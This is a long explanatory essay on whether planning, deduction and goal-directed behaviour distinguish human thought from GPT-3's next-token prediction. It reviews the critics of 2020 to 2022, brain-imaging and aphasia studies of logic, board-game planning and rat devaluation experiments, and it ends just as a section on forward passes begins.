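# Whether planning, deduction and goal-seeking separate human thought from text prediction

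## What is the claim that GPT-3 predicts text but does not plan, deduce or seek goals?

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. The American company OpenAI announced it in May 2020. Given a few lines of instruction, it produced news stories, jokes, working computer code and a plausible interview with a living philosopher. Some readers saw the beginnings of general intelligence in it. Many others said that it only continues text in a likely way, whereas humans also draw conclusions, make plans and pursue goals.

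The contrast between GPT-3 and human thought rests on one claim about people and another about the model, and either could be wrong on its own. If most human thinking turned out to be a kind of predicting what is likely to come next, the contrast would shrink even if the critics were right about GPT-3. GPT-3 is also an old model, and the abilities its critics found missing may be absent only from that network or from every system that learns by predicting text.

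### How GPT-3 writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. They trained it on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia. In training, the network receives the beginning of a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. An optimisation program then slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, for a text x₁, …, xₜ, …, xₙ, training lowers the average of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), and this average is the whole training score. With logarithms to base two, a token adds 1 bit to the total being averaged if the network gave it a probability of one half, and about 6.6 bits if the probability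 was one in a hundred. A model with only this training is called a base model, and GPT-3 was one.

GPT-3 makes each prediction in one forward pass, a single run of the network that turns the input text into probabilities for the next token. The pass goes through 96 transformer layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. A small program outside the network then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The network can take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time.

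Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, describe a prompt in which you pour yourself cranberry juice, absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, cannot smell it because you have a cold, and drink it because you are thirsty. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." It produced this sentence one token at a time. One pass through the model gave probabilities for what might follow the prompt, the program picked "You", another pass gave probabilities for what might follow "You", and so on to the full stop. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it picks randomly among the likely ones, so the same prompt can lead to different endings. GPT-3 could not delete anything it had written, whereas a person who had got as far as "You are now" might think about grape juice and start the sentence over.

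Users soon found that a language model could work through a problem in the text it writes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since updated) explains that large models solve more problems when the prompt includes worked examples with their intermediate steps, or just adds "Let's think step by step". The steps a model writes before its answer are called written reasoning, or chain of thought, and each step becomes input for the passes that follow. Developers later added reinforcement learning, in which a program scores whole outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A reasoning model is a language model trained further in this way to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The GPT-3 of 2020 had no such training, so conclusions about it can't be applied to reasoning models without fresh evidence.

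A mild version of the claim about goals appears in the paper that announced GPT-3. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI list among the model's limitations that its training counts every token equally, regardless of which ones matter. They suggest that it may be better to think of useful systems as acting towards goals rather than only predicting, and they name reinforcement learning as one way forward.

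### Planning, deduction and goal-directed behaviour

Planning means choosing present actions by working out which sequence of actions leads to a goal. Suppose a woman must be at the airport by ten, has an empty tank, and has to leave a key with a neighbour who goes out at eight. She plans when she works back from ten and decides to knock next door before she buys petrol. If she had followed a list her sister left her, she would still have arrived on time, but without planning. The definition covers how a person reaches an answer as well as the answer itself, which is much of the reason it is hard to judge whether a machine plans.

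Deduction means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. For example, if a pharmacy shuts on Sundays and today is Sunday, it must be shut today. Guessing from its dark windows that it is shut is sensible but isn't deduction, because a shop can be open with its lights off.

Behaviour is goal-directed when it changes with what the agent expects an action to bring about and how much the agent wants that result. Suppose a man gets up from his chair at eleven to make coffee. If his behaviour is goal-directed, he will stay seated if he learns that the tin is empty or if he has just had two cups. If he goes to the kitchen anyway because it is eleven, he is acting out of habit.

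Planning, deduction and goal-seeking overlap but are distinct. Planning always serves a goal, but the coffee drinker pursued a goal with hardly any plan, and anyone can deduce that the pharmacy is shut without wanting anything from it.

### The dispute of 2020 to 2022

Raymond Arnold, who writes on the forum LessWrong as Raemon, questioned whether human thought differs much from text prediction. In *What's Your Cognitive Algorithm?* (2020), he looked back at GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, and asked, "Am I just GPT-2?" He had put the question to two mathematician friends, and neither liked it much. One granted that most people recombine what their neighbours say, but held that this alone could not produce a civilisation. The other had watched students try to prove theorems by stringing buzzwords together, and said that real proofs need a clear understanding of the structure. Arnold agreed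 that such work involves something more, but did not think it was very much more.

On Arnold's account, a thought calls up associated thoughts, and the first one that seems good enough becomes the next thought. There is also a check for badness, an occasional sense that a recent thought was sloppy, shameful or too flimsy to build on. In his example, when a toddler who once burnt a hand on the stove thinks of touching it, the idea brings up "ow", which makes the action less likely. The toddler does not look several steps ahead. Arnold tested deduction on himself with a riddle in which a bat and a ball cost $2.25 together, the bat costs $2.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The first answer that comes to mind is 25 cents, but algebra gives 12.5 cents. He noticed that once he had remembered to do algebra, each line came to him by quick association, and that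 the real effort had gone into finding a riddle to try. Arnold thought GPT-2 lacked the check for badness, because nothing ever penalised it afterwards for careless thinking.

All of this rests on one man's introspection, and one commenter asked why anyone should trust that when people are so often wrong about how their own minds work. Another commenter raised an objection that seems to me more damaging, which is that Arnold had confused the rule by which a system learns with the habits it has learned.

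"It predicts the next word" describes how OpenAI trained the network. The training rule does not by itself establish that the trained network "only associates", because how a network is trained and what it then does can differ a great deal.

Kaj Sotala, who studies human expertise, replied under Arnold's post that people do more than associate. Drawing on the psychologist Gary Klein's research on firefighters, he divided expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation, and allowed that GPT-2 has something like pattern recognition. In one of Klein's cases, a commander sees flames climbing a laundry chute, recognises a vertical fire that has just started, and sends crews upstairs to spray water down on it. They report that the fire has already passed them. He didn't expect this, so he walks outside, sees smoke under the eaves, works out that the fire has reached the top floor, and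 switches to evacuating the building.

Another case comes closer to planning. A semiconscious woman was hanging over the metal supports of a highway sign, and a lieutenant had to get her down. He imagined fitting the standard rescue harness and saw that she might slide off while his crew sat her up. He imagined attaching it from behind and saw that lifting her would bend her back double. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reasons and chose a ladder belt, which firefighters wear over their coats. She slipped through it, and a firefighter on a ladder below caught her. The lieutenant was planning even though his plan failed, so a failed plan does not by itself show that a machine isn't planning.

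Sotala found that after training, GPT-2 no longer compares its predictions with what happened, so it cannot detect a surprise and investigate, as the commander did. It also does not simulate an imagined action to see the result. He was confident that a GPT model would not learn to fight fires from a task as static as text prediction, but unsure what neural networks with other training could learn. Whether a model can detect surprises also depends partly on how people use it, since a system that runs a program and then reads the error message gets information about the outcome.

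Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more". In one of their prompts, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. In another, someone who can't smell a drink of juice swallows it anyway, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead". Marcus and Davis argued that it wrote this because such words often follow sentences like those in the story. They also reported that GPT-3 called the juice safe when they recast the story as a multiple-choice question. They did not accept this as a defence of GPT-3, because nobody can tell beforehand which wording will work.

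Marcus and Davis's full record is more mixed than their essay. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) lists 157 trials, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis call these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had chosen hard prompts and thrown out the ones that a game running on GPT-3 handled sensibly. The prompt about the table appears twice in the list. At temperature 0, GPT-3's answer was to saw up the door. At a more random setting, it answered that you would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. This record is good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, but much weaker evidence that it could not reason. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander objected that Marcus had not supplied evidence for his position, whether or not it was right.

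Guillaume Thierry, a neuroscientist at Bangor University, went further than Marcus and Davis in *AI called GPT-3 can write like a human* (2020), calling GPT-3 "profoundly unable to reason" and a "language smoke machine". His two examples, the grape juice and the sawn door, add no new observations. He argues mainly from principle that the program takes in and produces language, and that nobody can reconstruct the thinking behind language without studying the thinking itself. Readers supply the coherence, he says, because human brains are used to finding it. This is a fair warning that fluent prose can fool readers, but no test result could count against a view that rules out reasoning in advance. Thierry also grants that science knows very little about how people think, which makes it hard to be sure what the machine is missing.

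Philosophers writing that summer were less certain. In *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, 2020), Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, describes giving GPT-3 examples in a language she had made up, from which it picked out the rule. She asks whether it had generalised or merely combined things it had seen, and doubts that the two are easy to tell apart. If she is right, the claim that GPT-3 only cuts and pastes needs a more precise definition before anyone can test it. In the same collection, David Chalmers writes that GPT-3 "does not look much like an agent" and seems to have no goals beyond completing text. He compares it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine that could drive them, and suggests that perhaps we should assess those larger systems for agency.

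In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker separated two questions that the others had tended to argue together: whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does, and whether making such models bigger is a good way to build capable machines. A machine may match a human ability and still be a poor theory of it, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Pinker answered no to the first question, for two reasons that did not depend on GPT-3's mistakes. GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words, which he estimated as about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child speaks quite well after three years. People also use language to express intentions, and he saw nothing in GPT-3 designed to take in or express one. On the second question, he doubted that bigger models would stop making such mistakes, though he admitted that the networks' abilities had already proved his intuitions wrong.

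### Three readings of the claim

The sentence "GPT-3 does not plan" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people responding to a meaning their opponent didn't intend.

The behaviour reading is that GPT-3 cannot do the tasks that people do by planning, deducing or pursuing a goal. Tests can settle this once someone has defined what counts as passing. Otherwise, an optimist will disagree with a critic about the same juice story, because the optimist accepts any wording that yields the right answer and the critic demands the right answer in every wording. A better model can also overturn the claim sooner on this reading than on the others.

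On the procedure reading, GPT-3 may well do the tasks, but by another method, such as matching the prompt to similar text. Marcus takes this view in *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3* (2022). He calls GPT-3's predictions "essentially regurgitation" and cites work in which a model's accuracy at arithmetic depended on how closely the sums resembled its training data. The forum post *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* makes a similar argument with a mathematical example. A network fitted to points on the curve y = x² will follow the curve between those points but miss it beyond them, because it has filled in the gaps without finding the rule. The post places GPT-3 mostly in what psychologists call System 1, which is quick and automatic thinking, rather than the slow and effortful System 2. Good scores do not refute this view. UCLA's *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student* describes psychologists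 who were surprised that a word predictor could reason at all, but who still could not say whether it had begun to think like a person or was doing something entirely different.

On the structure reading, people have a separate part for planning, deduction or goals, and GPT-3 does not. None of the writers above says outright that the human brain has such a part on top of a text predictor, though Arnold's check for badness comes closest. Sotala remarked that explanations of the transformer design describe nothing like mental simulation, and Steven Byrnes, in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, doubted that every useful kind of information processing fits into a pure transformer.

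GPT-3's lack of a separate planning module does not show that it could not plan, since a laptop can run a chess program without a chess chip. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, did have a separate part for looking ahead, a tree search that tried out sequences of moves before the program chose one. Without the search, its network still plays Go well, though not as well as with it. The network might simply recognise strong moves, or it might do some looking ahead within its layers, and no one can tell which from a diagram of its parts.

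## Do people have separate machinery for deduction, planning and goals?

People have separate machinery for deduction if some brain tissue does work that deduction needs and other activities, such as reading, do not. Neuroscientists look for such tissue by scanning healthy people to see where activity rises as a task demands more deduction, and by testing people with brain damage to see which abilities they keep. Behavioural experiments can show that people follow a procedure, such as looking several moves ahead in a game, but not that the procedure has its own brain tissue, because a general-purpose region might carry it out. The evidence on deduction comes largely from scans and patients, while most of the evidence on planning and goals comes from behaviour.

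### Deduction without the language areas

The language network is a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond whenever people read, listen or speak. It is the closest thing in the brain to a system that works on text. If it also did people's logical reasoning, human deduction might be a by-product of handling sentences, and the contrast with GPT-3 would be much weaker. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* by scanning the brains of 29 adults and giving reasoning problems to two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage.

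They used functional MRI, which detects the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Each participant first read sentences and strings of made-up words, and the researchers defined that person's language network as the areas that responded more to the sentences. Participants then did three reasoning tasks, each with a demanding condition and a similar but easier one. Subtracting brain activity in the easier condition from activity in the harder one was meant to leave mainly the activity due to reasoning.

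In the induction task, seventeen people had to work out a general rule from examples of one list of digits turning into another, such as 5 7 into 7 5 7. Other rules added 2 to every number or deleted repeats. After eight problems the researchers revealed the rule, and participants applied it to two more lists. Subtracting brain activity while applying a known rule from brain activity during the search shows what finding the rule requires.

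In the syllogism task, 23 people read two premises and judged whether a conclusion followed. The easy problems used modus ponens, which concludes that the "then" part is true because the "if" part is true. For example, given "If the block is large, then it is not yellow" and the fact that the block is large, it follows that it is not yellow. The hard problems used modus tollens, which concludes that the "if" part is false because the "then" part is false. Under the same rule, if the block is yellow, it is not large. Both kinds used nearly the same words and grammar, but participants were slower and less accurate on modus tollens. Half of the problems used nonsense words, as in "If the tep is ag", so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about blocks.

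In the matrix task, 17 people saw four geometric patterns and had to pick the one that did not belong. In the easy version, the odd one out was obvious. In the hard version, they had to guess the rule, which is induction, and eliminate the patterns that fit it, which is deduction.

Reading sentences raised the language network's signal by 1.55 per cent more than reading made-up words did. Hard syllogisms raised it no more than easy ones (the difference was −0.04). Hard patterns added 0.15, but this was not statistically reliable. Searching for a rule added 0.26, but the response was still no higher than the response to made-up words.

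Participants had to read the syllogisms, and the language network responded strongly to easy and hard ones alike. Modus ponens is deduction too, so subtracting the response to easy problems from the response to hard ones would hide any logical work that both require. However, the network responded about as strongly to ordinary sentences of similar length that had no logic in them, so it probably did little deduction on top of the reading.

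Two patients, S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, had extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal language areas, one from a stroke and the other from an infection inside the skull. They scored at or near chance on grammar tests and had great trouble telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". On a paper version of the digit task, S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed reliably from 40 healthy people of similar age. They could sometimes convey a rule with gestures or a sketch, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. On a standard matrix test, they solved 25 and 26 of 30 problems, 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

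Two patients is a small sample, but aphasia this severe is rare, and even one person who reasons well without grammar shows that it is possible. A more serious limit is that the patients could not attempt the verbal syllogisms, so the evidence that deduction survives the loss of language rests on the matrix test, which mixes deduction with induction. Kean and colleagues also did not examine how people acquire logic. Both men had been fluent speakers until middle age and may have learned to reason with the help of language. In the research on children that Kean and colleagues review, one team concludes that infants who cannot yet talk are capable of simple either-or reasoning, but others have seen children of two and a half fail at it.

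If the language network doesn't do the deducing, other brain areas must. Hard syllogisms did not engage the obvious candidate, the multiple demand network, which is a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that become active in almost any demanding task. The researchers located this network by having people remember the positions of four or eight squares in a grid, and it did respond strongly when people searched for a rule or studied hard patterns. A search of the whole brain found several other frontal and parietal areas that were more active for modus tollens than for modus ponens.

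A preprint from the same group, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, makes it less likely that these areas are specialized for deduction alone. It describes a network of frontal areas that is distinct from the language and multiple demand networks, and from the networks for reasoning about physical objects and about other people. The areas respond to deduction, but also to induction, matrix problems, multiplication and division. These findings are compatible with the published result, because searching for a rule could engage both this network and the multiple demand network. The best candidate for a deduction area is therefore an area for abstract formal problems in general.

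Other groups disagree about where deduction happens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, pooled 38 articles with inconsistent findings and found activity mainly in left frontal and parietal areas. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, put the critical network on the right. They studied patients with brain damage, which can show that a region is necessary, whereas a scan shows only that it is active. The research covered 247 patients with damage confined to one area, according to ABN's *Unlocking the Brain’s Logic Center*. The studies used different tests of deduction, which may explain some of the disagreement.

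### When people fail to deduce

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a reasoning problem that most people get wrong. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. People must decide which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is E and 7. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. When Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird pooled early results in 1970, only 5 of 128 people had chosen just E and 7, and the most common choice was E and 4. Seeing that the 7 matters requires reasoning backward, as in modus tollens.

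The same logic becomes much easier in a familiar setting. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine they were police officers enforcing a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards showed a beer, a Coke, the age 22 and the age 16, and nearly three quarters of the students correctly picked the beer and age 16 cards. If people had a general device for deduction that worked on any premises, the change from vowels to beer should not have made so much difference.

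People's existing beliefs also affect how they judge an argument, which psychologists call belief bias. For example, many people accept that if no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, then some addictive things are not cigarettes. That conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. In experiments that Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard published in 1983, people accepted 71 per cent of invalid conclusions that were believable and only 10 per cent of invalid conclusions that were unbelievable. Logic still had a considerable effect, because they accepted 56 per cent of unbelievable conclusions that did follow. Someone who judged by plausibility alone would have accepted valid and invalid ones equally often. Researchers have since found a similar bias in language models.

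Mistakes like these are compatible with a separate part for deduction, since a person may have one and not use it. They may also happen because a quick answer comes to mind first. *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain* reviews brain scans of people solving problems in which they have to suppress a wrong answer that comes to mind. In one experiment, participants judged whether a pair such as an A and a diamond breaks the rule "if there is not a B there is a triangle". A right frontal area, areas near the midline and parts of the parietal lobe were more active when the items on the screen looked less like the ones in the rule. Kean's syllogisms about blocks and teps contained little to suppress, which may be why the multiple demand network showed little activity. If so, deduction about cigarettes or politics would require people to suppress their first answers as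 well as reason logically.

However, people seem to draw some easy inferences whether they mean to or not, so it is too simple to assign deduction to slow, careful thought and association to fast thought. When experimenters tell people to ignore logic and judge only whether a conclusion is believable, its validity still interferes with their judgments. In some experiments, it interferes more than belief does when people are trying to judge validity.

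People can miss more through inattention than through faulty logic. Sarah Constantin (2019) wrote in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* that samples from GPT-2 all looked normal when she skimmed them. When she concentrated, she noticed that a herd of unicorns named after their single horn had four horns a sentence later, and that in a scene from Tolkien the morning mist cleared as the day turned to dusk. A sample about Spanish history, which interested her, immediately struck her as absurd, but one about video games, which bored her, seemed fine. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass for human "against humans on autopilot", and suspected that people who aren't concentrating produce text in much the same way as GPT-2.

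Constantin's wider evidence is anecdotal. She interviewed job applicants with advanced degrees in biology who struck her as bright, and most of them could not solve a simple word problem about probability. Two readers replied that they could usually tell from conversation how clever someone was, and she conceded that her experience was probably less universal than she had assumed. Her point about attention doesn't depend on this evidence. If people talk, skim and agree for much of the day without checking whether one claim follows from another, anyone comparing GPT-3 with human thought has to specify which kind of human thought they mean. The critics of 2020 compared GPT-3's ordinary output with people's most careful thinking.

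### Looking ahead in a board game

Planning is harder to detect than deduction, because a good move may come from looking ahead or from recognising a familiar pattern. Most of the evidence comes from chess players, but chess is so complicated that researchers struggle to predict an individual player's moves. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, therefore used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are easy to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion possible positions.

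The researchers wrote a program that chooses moves the way they thought people might. It first scores a position by counting patterns, such as pieces that are close to forming a row, and giving each pattern a weight. It then looks ahead by scoring the positions that several moves lead to, and extends the most promising one by scoring the opponent's replies. In one of their examples, the best first move scores 2.3, but one of the opponent's replies would lower the score to 0.3. The opponent can be expected to choose that reply, so the move is now worth 0.3. The program compares this with its other options to choose which line to explore next. It drops lines that look bad early on, and it sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do. Planning depth is the length of the line that the program rates as best play for both sides when it stops.

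To estimate how far ahead a person plans, the researchers adjusted the program's settings until its moves matched that person's as closely as possible, then measured the depth of its search. For 40 people who played one another, the fitted programs predicted 41 per cent of the moves not used in the fitting, far more than picking empty squares at random would. The researchers tried 22 other versions of the program, and those without any search predicted people's moves less accurately.

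Very different procedures can lead to the same moves, so matching players' choices doesn't prove that they plan. Van Opheusden and colleagues therefore also compared the program with what players do before they move. Players tended to take longer over positions in which the program built a larger tree of possibilities, though the correlation was modest, about 0.35. An eye tracker recorded which empty squares ten other players looked at. Where they looked correlated at 0.54 with the squares the program visited in its search, and the match came partly from sequences that reached up to seven moves ahead. A player who simply recognised a good square would have little reason to look at squares that matter only several moves later.

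Thirty people then played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all, and they overlooked fewer patterns, but they did not get better at weighing the patterns they saw. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, also used in chess. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Planning also deepened with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile app. These players started out worse at weighing patterns, and they did improve at it.

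Players probably look fewer moves ahead than the estimated four to six. They report looking less far, and the fitted program often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing. When the researchers let it stop earlier, the estimated depth fell but still increased with practice. An experiment with time limits offers further support. People who had 20 seconds for a move planned deeper than those who had 5, but they did not play any better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

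The experiment does not separate planning from pattern recognition. The program uses pattern recognition at every step of its search to score the positions it considers, and the stronger players were also better at remembering the patterns it relies on. The researchers suggest that people who see these patterns more sharply can judge more positions per second and so look further ahead. AlphaGo combined recognition and search in a similar way, with search as a separate part of the program, but nobody scanned the players' brains to find out whether their search is separate too. Van Opheusden and colleagues leave that open, and predict only that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, will track the value of imagined positions.

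### Acting for an outcome

Psychologists have used rats to test whether an action is aimed at a goal or done out of habit. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) taught hungry rats to press a lever for food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on the lever. They then gave half of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the other half an aversion to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the rats had worked for sugar pellets, and the aversion came from injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill after eating. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

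The design depends on the lever being empty. If pressing had still produced pellets, simple punishment could explain why the rats stopped, since each press would have led to a nasty taste. Without pellets, a rat could press less only by combining two things it had learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. Teaching half of the rats to dislike the free food rules out the possibility that illness merely made them sluggish. Psychologists call the procedure outcome devaluation.

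Rats can also act out of habit. Rats that practised for much longer before the illness keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* traces this finding to Adams and cites many replications.

Even goal-directed behaviour in a rat can have more than one mechanism. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. After a single injection that made them ill, given straight after the sugar water, the rats did less of the second action the next day but not of the first. In a further experiment, rats cut back on the second action without tasting the sugar water again, but cut back on the first only if they had tasted it again after being ill and so had found out that they disliked it.

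Habits have proved surprisingly difficult to produce in people in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts. In one, people practised a response that prevented an electric shock, and long practice did not make them selectively continue it once the shock was no longer a threat. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters can also mistake goal-directed actions for habits when they have not made the outcome sufficiently worthless, because a participant who still slightly wants the reward has a good reason to keep working for it.

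In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) looked for both kinds of behaviour in the same person, using the two-step task, which researchers later gave to GPT-3. In each round, a player chooses between two symbols. Symbol A usually leads to, say, a pink screen and symbol B to a blue one, but each leads to the other screen three times in ten. On the second screen, the player makes another choice and either wins money or does not. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

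The task separates two ways of learning from a win. A model-free learner repeats choices that led to a win, which is how a habit forms. A model-based learner uses its knowledge of which symbol leads where to work out what each symbol is now worth.

To see the difference in numbers, treat each screen as a single gamble and suppose that everything starts with a value of 0.5. After each round, the learner moves a value halfway towards the result, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This is a simplified form of the updating rule in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*. Now the player picks A, lands on blue by bad luck, and wins. The model-free learner raises A from 0.5 to 0.75 and picks A again. The model-based learner raises the blue screen to 0.75 and calculates:

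A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It switches to B, the symbol it did not choose, because B is the better route to blue.

| Result of choosing A | Model-free values | Next choice | Model-based values | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink (usual), win | A 0.75, B 0.50 | A | A 0.675, B 0.575 | A |
| Pink (usual), no win | A 0.25, B 0.50 | B | A 0.325, B 0.425 | B |
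| Blue (rare), win | A 0.75, B 0.50 | A | A 0.575, B 0.675 | B |
| Blue (rare), no win | A 0.25, B 0.50 | B | A 0.425, B 0.325 | A |

The two learners choose differently only after a rare transition, so those rounds show which kind of learning a person is using. Seventeen people played 201 rounds each. As a group, they were more likely to repeat a choice that had been rewarded, but they also took into account whether the transition had been rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of both methods to each person's choices, the typical weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based.

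Those percentages depend on how well the players understood the game. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, gave more detailed instructions and found mainly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple habit. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* they suggest that a player who plans with a mistaken idea of the rules can appear to choose by habit. Conversely, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that in some versions of the task a model-free learner can look model-based. A single score on the two-step task is therefore weak evidence about how a person or machine is choosing.

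Daw's team also scanned the players' brains as they chose. They concentrated on the ventral striatum, a deep area where activity changes when a reward is better or worse than expected. This signal reflected both kinds of learning, in proportions that matched each player's choices. Most researchers had thought it belonged to the habit system alone, in which case it would not have depended on which symbol leads where, even in players who used that knowledge. One explanation that Daw and colleagues offer is that planning trains habit, so that the brain can work out a good choice once, store the answer, and later repeat it without planning again.

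In rats, however, damage to brain areas associated with habit leaves goal-directed behaviour largely intact, and damage to areas associated with goals leaves habit intact. So the two systems can work separately, even if they normally share information.

### How separate the parts are

The strongest evidence that people have separate machinery is the division between logic and language. A man who can't work out from a sentence who splashed whom can still discover the rule behind a list of digits, so that reasoning must happen outside the system that assembles sentences. Nobody has shown that any brain region is devoted to deduction alone, and the best candidate is also used for multiplication. There is good evidence that people follow a procedure when they plan, but little evidence about where in the brain this happens. Goal-directed behaviour and habit look separable in rats with brain injuries,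 but they seem thoroughly mixed in healthy people.

A brain area that is separate from language could still work by prediction. The areas that respond to modus tollens lie outside the language network, but they might have learned to do this by predicting what follows from what in sums, objects or other people's arguments. None of these experiments tested how those areas learn. People do deduce, plan and act for outcomes, at least when they are paying attention, and they can do some of it with hardly any grammar. It is still unknown whether this requires a part of the brain that works on a different principle from prediction.

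## Can training on next-word prediction produce planning and deduction?

GPT-3 was scored in training only on how well it predicted the next token. People used planning and deduction to write much of its training text, so a network may have to do some of both to predict that text well. Many critics instead took the scoring method to mean that GPT-3 could learn only likely sequences of words.

### The case that it can

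Suppose a training text contains the sentence "387 plus 456 is 843", with each digit as a separate token. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth adds about 3.3 bits to its loss for every digit of the answer. If the network can do the sum, it gives the right digits probabilities close to one and adds almost nothing. Training lowers the loss, so it favours changes that bring the network closer to adding. The same applies to directions to a museum, where the first turning depends on the whole route, and to a proof, where each line has to follow from the lines above it.

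Writing one word at a time does not rule out planning either. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Even if an author plans a whole story before writing the first word, some next-token predictor would produce the same stories with the same probabilities. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this perhaps the most tempting defence of language models, but it shows only that such a predictor exists, and training might never find it. A network can also lower its total prediction error by memorising common sums or the usual wording of directions, without learning to add or plan a route.

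In February 2026, Scott Alexander made a more general argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He thinks people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" confuse what it was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected human genes for survival and reproduction. A genome is too small to hold a language or a mother's face, so it builds a brain that learns from experience, and this learning produces the circuits people use for arithmetic. Someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, even though selection for reproduction shaped their brain. Similarly, a company chooses a learning rule that rewards good predictions, and the trained network may make them by any method that works.

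Alexander's example comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, Claude has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains and how many will fit. It represents these numbers as positions on spirals in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the spirals. Predicting a line break is next-token prediction, and training on it produced a calculation that nobody designed. Counting characters is not planning, though. Alexander's argument removes one objection to the idea that such training can produce planning, because it shows that the training rule doesn't dictate how a network makes its predictions, but it doesn't show that any particular network has learned to plan.

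Alexander also compares next-word training with how people learn. According to predictive coding theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and adjusts its connections when a prediction is wrong. If people learned to plan and deduce this way, prediction has already produced both abilities in humans. Alexander calls the likeness very close but not exact, and he admits that his example of a child learning addition by predicting the teacher's next word is oversimplified.

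The differences matter especially for planning. A child who reaches for a cup finds out what reaching does, while GPT-3 was trained to predict other people's words and got no information about the results of anything it had written. People also learn from rewards, as the players in Daw's two-step task did, so prediction may not fully explain human planning. Two systems that both learn by prediction can also make their predictions in quite different ways. Steven Byrnes, whose doubts about transformers came up earlier, agrees that the human cortex learns by predicting its input. But he thinks it makes those predictions by searching for a combination of mental models that fits, which is why someone can stare at a photograph for a minute before suddenly seeing a camouflaged animal. If he is right, GPT-3 and the brain have a similar training signal but use different procedures. I think the comparison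 is a useful reason not to dismiss prediction, but an unsettled theory of the brain can't establish what a transformer has learned.

### How much fits into one forward pass

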